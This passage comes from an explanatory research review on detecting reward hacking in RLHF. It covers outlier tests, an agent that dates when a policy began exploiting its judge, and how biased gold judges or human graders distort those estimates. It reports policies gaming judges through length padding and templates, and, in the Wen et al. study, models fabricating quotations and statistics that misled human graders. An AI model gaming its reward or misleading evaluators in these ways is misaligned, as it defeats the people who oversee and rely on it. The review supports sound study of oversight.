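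In a run with an ordinary reward model on helpfulness prompts, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700, when outliers appeared, and stayed high. But nobody compared the timing of the jump with a gold curve from the same run. The method also works only in the space of a reward model with the bottleneck, so a developer who uses another reward model has to train one with the bottleneck as a monitor.

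Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, turn this idea into a statistical test. They describe the SFT model's answers in the compressed space by their mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and measure how far a new answer's vector $h$ lies from them with the squared Mahalanobis distance:

$$D^2 = (h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)$$

This distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where SFT answers vary little. If the SFT answers follow a normal distribution, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives each answer a p-value. Miao and colleagues flag answers with a p-value below a threshold such as 0.01 and call the flagged share the Mahalanobis outlier probability. A threshold of 0.01 would flag about 1 percent of ordinary SFT answers by chance, so the measure has a baseline, unlike the cluster separation index.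 They propose it for early stopping and report the same outlier pattern across four language models and 15 datasets.

Outlier measures are probably better at detecting degenerate answers than gradual padding. If the bottleneck discards length because it carries little information about preferences, an answer with two extra summaries may end up in almost the same place as one without them. An answer could also be an outlier because it is much better than anything the SFT model wrote. Outliers can show a developer where to look, but not which feature stopped tracking quality.

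### Finding the onset from training logs

Runs with a planted bias can be used to test methods for finding when reward hacking begins. Wang, Hao and colleagues did this with six runs in CHERRL, their testbed that adds a bonus to an ordinary judge's score whenever an answer contains a chosen feature. Their reference date is the step at which that feature has become common in high-scoring answers and the score with the bonus has diverged from the clean score, which leaves the bonus out. Twelve settings of the thresholds give a range of dates for each run, and these ranges are between 4 and 142 steps wide.

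Their detector, the Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA), is a language model with tools for reading answers, counting patterns, running code and tracking hypotheses. It has access to the prompts, answers, rubrics, step numbers and proxy scores, but not the clean scores or the bonus. The comparison includes two fixed monitors, which read three examples, including the policy's reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judge each step separately. It also includes Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with several underlying models.

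| Detector | Total error (steps) | Average error per detected run | Total error outside the reference ranges | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 20 | 11 | 0 |
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 28 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 33 | 80 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet | 269 | 45 | 86 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Opus | 274 | 46 | 224 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Haiku | 420 | 70 | 329 | 0 |
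| Fixed monitor | 217 | 72 | 172 | 3 |
| Fixed monitor with proxy scores | 300 | 100 | 255 | 3 |

Most of RHDA's error with Qwen3.5-plus came from one run, in which it was 82 steps late but still inside the 142-step reference range. Both fixed monitors missed all three medical runs, and access to the proxy scores didn't help. The fixed monitors were also unstable. When Wang and colleagues repeated the test on four of the runs, the step the fixed monitor picked typically varied by about 160 steps between attempts, compared with about 8 for RHDA.

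The difference probably comes from how the detectors search. A single answer that ends with a friendly offer of more help looks harmless, and the pattern is visible only when a detector compares early answers with late ones. In its successful attempts, RHDA sampled the whole run, guessed the feature, found two checkpoints between which it became common, and examined the steps between them. In an exploratory attempt with a different model, it compared only the first and last checkpoints and dated the onset to step 631, the last one, although the reference onset was step 116. An RHDA search with Qwen3.5-plus costs about 5 cents.

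These results come from six runs, each with one planted feature that is usually obvious in the text, and at least one of the runs was also used to develop the agent. The agent was better at dating a change than at explaining it. In 3 of its 12 main results, it named length or verbosity as the mechanism, although none of the runs had a planted bonus for length. The agent estimates when a policy began to exploit the judge, which can be long before or after a feature such as length stops improving answers. A developer could use that date to choose which checkpoints to examine first with the slope procedure.

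## How far a held-out judge can be trusted as the reference

Every estimate of when a feature decoupled from quality depends on the gold judge. If the judge slightly overrates long answers, the gold score peaks late and length seems to help for longer than it did. If the judge underrates them, the estimate is too early, and the gold curve looks equally plausible either way.

### A fixed bias that bends the curve

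Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in the gold judge only moves the whole gold score curve up or down, so the bias can't make the gold score fall while the proxy score rises.

This holds when the bias is the same size on every answer. But a judge can also be consistently wrong about the value of each unit of a feature, and then its error grows as answers gain more of that feature, even if the judge doesn't change. For example, if it gives 2 points too many per hundred tokens throughout the run, its average score is 2 points too high when answers average 100 tokens and 10 points too high when they average 500.

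In the worked length example, the true quality of an answer of $L$ hundred tokens is $6L - L^2$. If the gold judge overrates each answer by $c$ points per hundred tokens, its score is $6L - L^2 + cL$, which peaks at $L = 3 + c/2$.

| Length (tokens) | True quality | Gold judge underpays by 2 | Gold judge overpays by 2 | Gold judge overpays by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| 200 | 8 | **4** | 12 | 16 |
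| 300 | **9** | 3 | 15 | 21 |
| 400 | 8 | 0 | **16** | 24 |
| 500 | 5 | −5 | 15 | **25** |

The judge that under-rewards length puts the peak at 200 tokens instead of 300, and the one that over-rewards it by 2 puts the peak at 400. If answers grow by 100 tokens every 100 steps, each judge misplaces the peak by 100 steps. The judge in the last column has the same bias as the proxy judge, so its score rises until training ends with answers at 500 tokens, and a developer would conclude that length never stopped tracking quality.

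The flatter the top of the quality curve, the more a given bias moves the peak. If true quality were $3L - L^2/2$, it would also peak at 300 tokens, but a bias of 2 points in either direction would move the peak to 100 or 500 tokens. This matters in practice because many measured gold curves are nearly flat at the top.

The held-out judge's bias also affects the feature–quality slope estimated at each checkpoint. A judge that overrates answers by $c$ per hundred tokens adds $c$ to every estimated slope, and scoring more answers only narrows the interval around the wrong value.

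Some biases behave as the argument assumes. In the rent-seeking paper, Wang and colleagues found that proxy judges overscored answers from their own model family by about 0.1 standard deviations, relative to proxies from other families. This bias hardly changed under stronger selection for high proxy scores. After reinforcement learning had moved the policies 4 nats from their SFT models, the capture index differed by only 0.002 between same-family and cross-family pairings, with an interval from −0.100 to 0.101. A gold judge with this kind of bias would probably still identify the right peak.

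Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions would hold if the gold judge had a constant bias, but not if its bias depended on the answers the policy writes. Their best additional evidence is the late science answers, which were visibly mostly template text. This evidence supports the 21.5-point fall on science more than the 3-point fall on medical prompts, which a modest bias against longer answers might produce. They report no comparison between their gold judge and human graders.

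### Which way the gold judges lean

The gold reward in the rent-seeking paper scored the shorter answer higher in 55.6 percent of preference pairs, so it may undervalue length. In the WebGPT data that Singhal and colleagues used, human labelers chose the longer answer in 55.7 percent of pairs, although the prompts and answers were different. If the gold reward does undervalue length, using it as the reference places decoupling too early.

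A small bias in the gold reward could change one of the paper's results. The gold slopes on log length were +0.05 and +0.06 for the Qwen policies and −0.05 and −0.07 for the Llama policies. If the gold reward undervalued length by 0.06 throughout, the true slopes would be about +0.11 and +0.12 for Qwen and +0.01 and −0.01 for Llama, so length would have been roughly neutral for the Llama policies rather than harmful. The difference between the Qwen and Llama slopes would stay the same, because a constant error cancels when the same judge scores both.

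The same model can also reverse its preference when its instructions change. The panel that Mahmoud and colleagues used preferred the trained medical policy when judging with the rubric and the starting model when judging without it, so it would probably place the start of decoupling later with the rubric.

### What the calibration figures measure

Most studies check their gold judge against other AI judges, and only some check it against people or known answers. The panel's results below use macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for criteria that experts marked as met and for those they marked as not met. A score of 100 means perfect agreement with the experts.

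| Reference | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two 8B reward models, rent-seeking paper | Each other | Correlation of 0.925, same preferred answer in 91.4% of pairs |
| Average of the two | Two Gemma 4 judges | Agreement on 85.4% and 86.4% of pairs |
| Average of the two | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Agreement on 87.0% of the pairs Haiku decided |
| Each member of the three-model panel | Majority of the other two | Agreement on 95–97% of criteria |
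| Each member of the panel | Medical and science experts | Macro-F1 of 79.4–81.3 |
| Unanimous rejection by the panel | The same experts | Macro-F1 of 80.5 (medical) and 80.3 (science) |
| Answer-key program for math problems | Manual check of 300 solutions marked wrong | 5.7% were correct |

In one test, Claude Haiku 5.5 picked the same position in both orders for 23.8 percent of pairs. Wang and colleagues treat these pairs as abstentions. Counting each abstention as half agreement lowers the model's agreement with the gold reward to about 79 percent.

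Agreement between two judges doesn't show that they are accurate. The two reward models disagreed on 8.6 percent of pairs. If each pair has a better answer, one model was wrong on each of those pairs, so their average error rate is at least 4.3 percent. It could be much higher, because both models could be wrong on pairs where they agree.

A high correlation also does little to rule out a small length bias. At a correlation of 0.925, the two models' scores for the same answer typically differ by about 0.4 standard deviations. A length bias of 0.07 per log unit is enough to reverse the sign of the Llama slopes, but it changes a score by only 0.05 when an answer doubles in length.

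A more direct check is to train on the gold reward and have a different judge score the result. When Wang and colleagues did this, the Gemma models preferred the final Qwen policy to the SFT model in 75.7 percent of comparisons, up from 66.6 percent with the proxy reward. The gold reward therefore seems to measure something that judges from an unrelated family also score highly, though both could share a bias.

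The comparison with experts used about 3,200 criterion-level labels in each domain. On these labels, gpt-oss-120b, the stronger proxy judge, scored 80.2 on medical criteria and 80.1 on science, as high as the panel members. GPT-4o mini scored 76.3 on medical criteria and 74.5 on science.

The expert labels support using the panel to check GPT-4o mini, but they don't show that the panel is more accurate than gpt-oss-120b. When the panel and gpt-oss-120b disagree, the panel might be wrong. The exploitation rates of 15 to 28 percent in the runs with gpt-oss-120b are therefore harder to interpret than the much higher rates with GPT-4o mini.

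The experts also graded answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not by the trained policies. A panel that grades ordinary answers well might do worse on answers from a policy trained for hundreds of steps to get high scores from a similar judge.

An answer key avoids most of these problems because the length and tone of a solution don't affect whether its final number is right. Grading errors may still change during training. If a policy adopts a format that the grading program can't read, measured accuracy drops even though the solutions are no worse. A key also exists only for questions with one checkable answer, so it can't be used to judge whether another paragraph improves the burn answer.

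### Human graders

Human graders can also give too much credit to the features that training increases. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) varied the assertiveness of answers written by language models and found that it skewed how many factual errors annotators thought the answers contained. Steyvers and colleagues' participants showed a similar bias toward length, since they had more confidence in long explanations. Graders with these biases would tend to place the start of decoupling too late in training.

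Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether human grading gets worse as a policy is trained. They used two tasks with known answers, QuALITY and APPS. In QuALITY, a model reads a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chooses between two answers to a question and argues for its choice. APPS is a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each.

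They trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO. On QuALITY, they used two reward models in separate runs, one trained on people's evaluations of such arguments and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. On APPS, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

The graders were 35 experienced readers for QuALITY and 10 students with Python experience for APPS. They had 3 minutes per answer on QuALITY and 10 minutes on APPS, and earned more for correct verdicts. Each setting used 250 randomly chosen questions, and graders didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after reinforcement learning. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that graders accepted, measured on questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

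| Task and reward | Change in human approval (points) | Grader error rate, before → after | False positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings, while correctness barely improved. The graders used the full three minutes on QuALITY before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so reduced effort doesn't explain their errors. Wen and colleagues found that the trained QuALITY models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. In one example, a model supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with fabricated quotations full of statistics, and a grader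 cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

A rising false positive rate can make a policy seem to improve when it hasn't. Suppose half of a policy's answers are correct throughout training, and graders approve a constant 80 percent of the correct ones. If the share of wrong answers they approve rises from 47 to 70 percent, their overall approval rate rises from 63.5 to 75 percent.

Researchers can correct for known error rates. If graders approve a share $t$ of correct answers and a share $f$ of wrong ones, the share of correct answers is

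$$\frac{\text{approval} - f}{t - f}$$

With $t = 0.80$ and $f = 0.70$, the late approval of 75 percent gives the correct result of 50 percent. With the early value of $f = 0.47$, it gives 85 percent. Error rates measured only at the start of training are therefore little use for later checkpoints.

The QuALITY graders were weak even before the model was trained, with an error rate of over 40 percent on a choice between two answers. They had three minutes for a 5,000-token passage, which would require reading over 1,200 words per minute. Experts without a time limit would probably have been harder to mislead. Wen and colleagues graded only the models before and after training, so their results can't show when during training approval and correctness diverged.

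There is also reason to doubt that ordinary training caused the effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and attributed much of the result to bugs that made the training setup unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. In another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, they say their evidence is not comprehensive.

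The critique weakens the claim that standard RLHF makes models misleading more than it weakens the evidence about human graders, because the bugs it describes are in the training setup. People still accepted more wrong answers from the trained models than from the original ones. This shows that a human grader's error rate can change with the policy, but not how often this happens in a normal run.

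Stiennon and colleagues (2020) provide the best evidence on how human ratings change with optimization. They had people compare summaries from policies optimized to different degrees against the same reward model. Their preference for the summaries rose under light optimization, then fell while the reward model's predictions kept rising. People can therefore detect a reversal, at least when the texts are short and the graders are well trained.

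### Errors that judges share

Using judges from several model families reduces errors specific to one family, but not errors that all the families make. Mahmoud and colleagues say they cannot rule out failures that their panel shares with the proxy judges. Their calibration figures suggest that the panel members make many of the same errors. If each member were right 80 percent of the time and made mistakes independently, any two would agree on 68 percent of criteria, but the members agreed with each other on 95 to 97 percent.

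This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different answers and macro-F1 only approximates the percentage of correct verdicts. Some of the shared errors may also be the experts' mistakes, which would make all three judges seem wrong at once.

Wen and colleagues' programming data allow the same check for people. The graders' verdicts correlated 0.49 with the full set of tests and 0.63 with one another. If their errors were independent, the correlation between graders would be about 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. They probably agreed more than that because they checked programs in similar ways, writing an average of 2.4 simple tests and rarely trying large or complicated inputs. Adding more graders who do the same wouldn't find the remaining bugs.

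Combining proxy judges from two families didn't solve the problem in the rent-seeking runs. Wang and colleagues trained a Qwen policy on the lower of the Qwen and Llama proxies' scores, so an answer needed high scores from both to earn a high reward. Answers grew to 728 tokens, compared with 420 under the Qwen proxy alone, and the policy's win rate against the SFT model fell from 66.6 to 61.4 percent. Both proxies gave extra credit for length, so taking the lower score couldn't remove that credit.

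In Liu and colleagues' runs, the exploit that fooled gpt-oss-120b also fooled GPT-4.1. Both are OpenAI models, so this is weaker evidence about whether models from different developers share errors.

To test a gold judge for length bias, researchers can add text with no new information to answers from early and late checkpoints, then have the judge score both versions. If 100 tokens of padding raise the score by 0.5 points, the judge over-rewards the padding by at least that much, and by more if the padding makes the answer worse. Testing judges from several families on the same answers would show whether they share the bias. Soumik's expansion pairs suggest that some do, since Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemini models all tended to pick the longer version. But the padding a policy learns to write may differ from the test padding, and a judge could detect one and not the other.

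Experts can also grade a sample from an early, a middle and a late checkpoint. With 200 wrong answers from each, the estimated false positive rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a rise as large as the one Wen and colleagues measured would be easy to detect. A much smaller bias might be enough to move a flat peak by 100 steps, and detecting it could take thousands of expert grades.

When experts are too expensive, two gold judges with known and opposite biases can give a range for the true peak. In the worked example, the judge that under-rewards length puts the peak at 200 tokens and the one that over-rewards it by 2 puts it at 400, so the true peak is between them. This doesn't work if both judges are biased in the same direction, which is a real risk with AI judges that favor longer answers.
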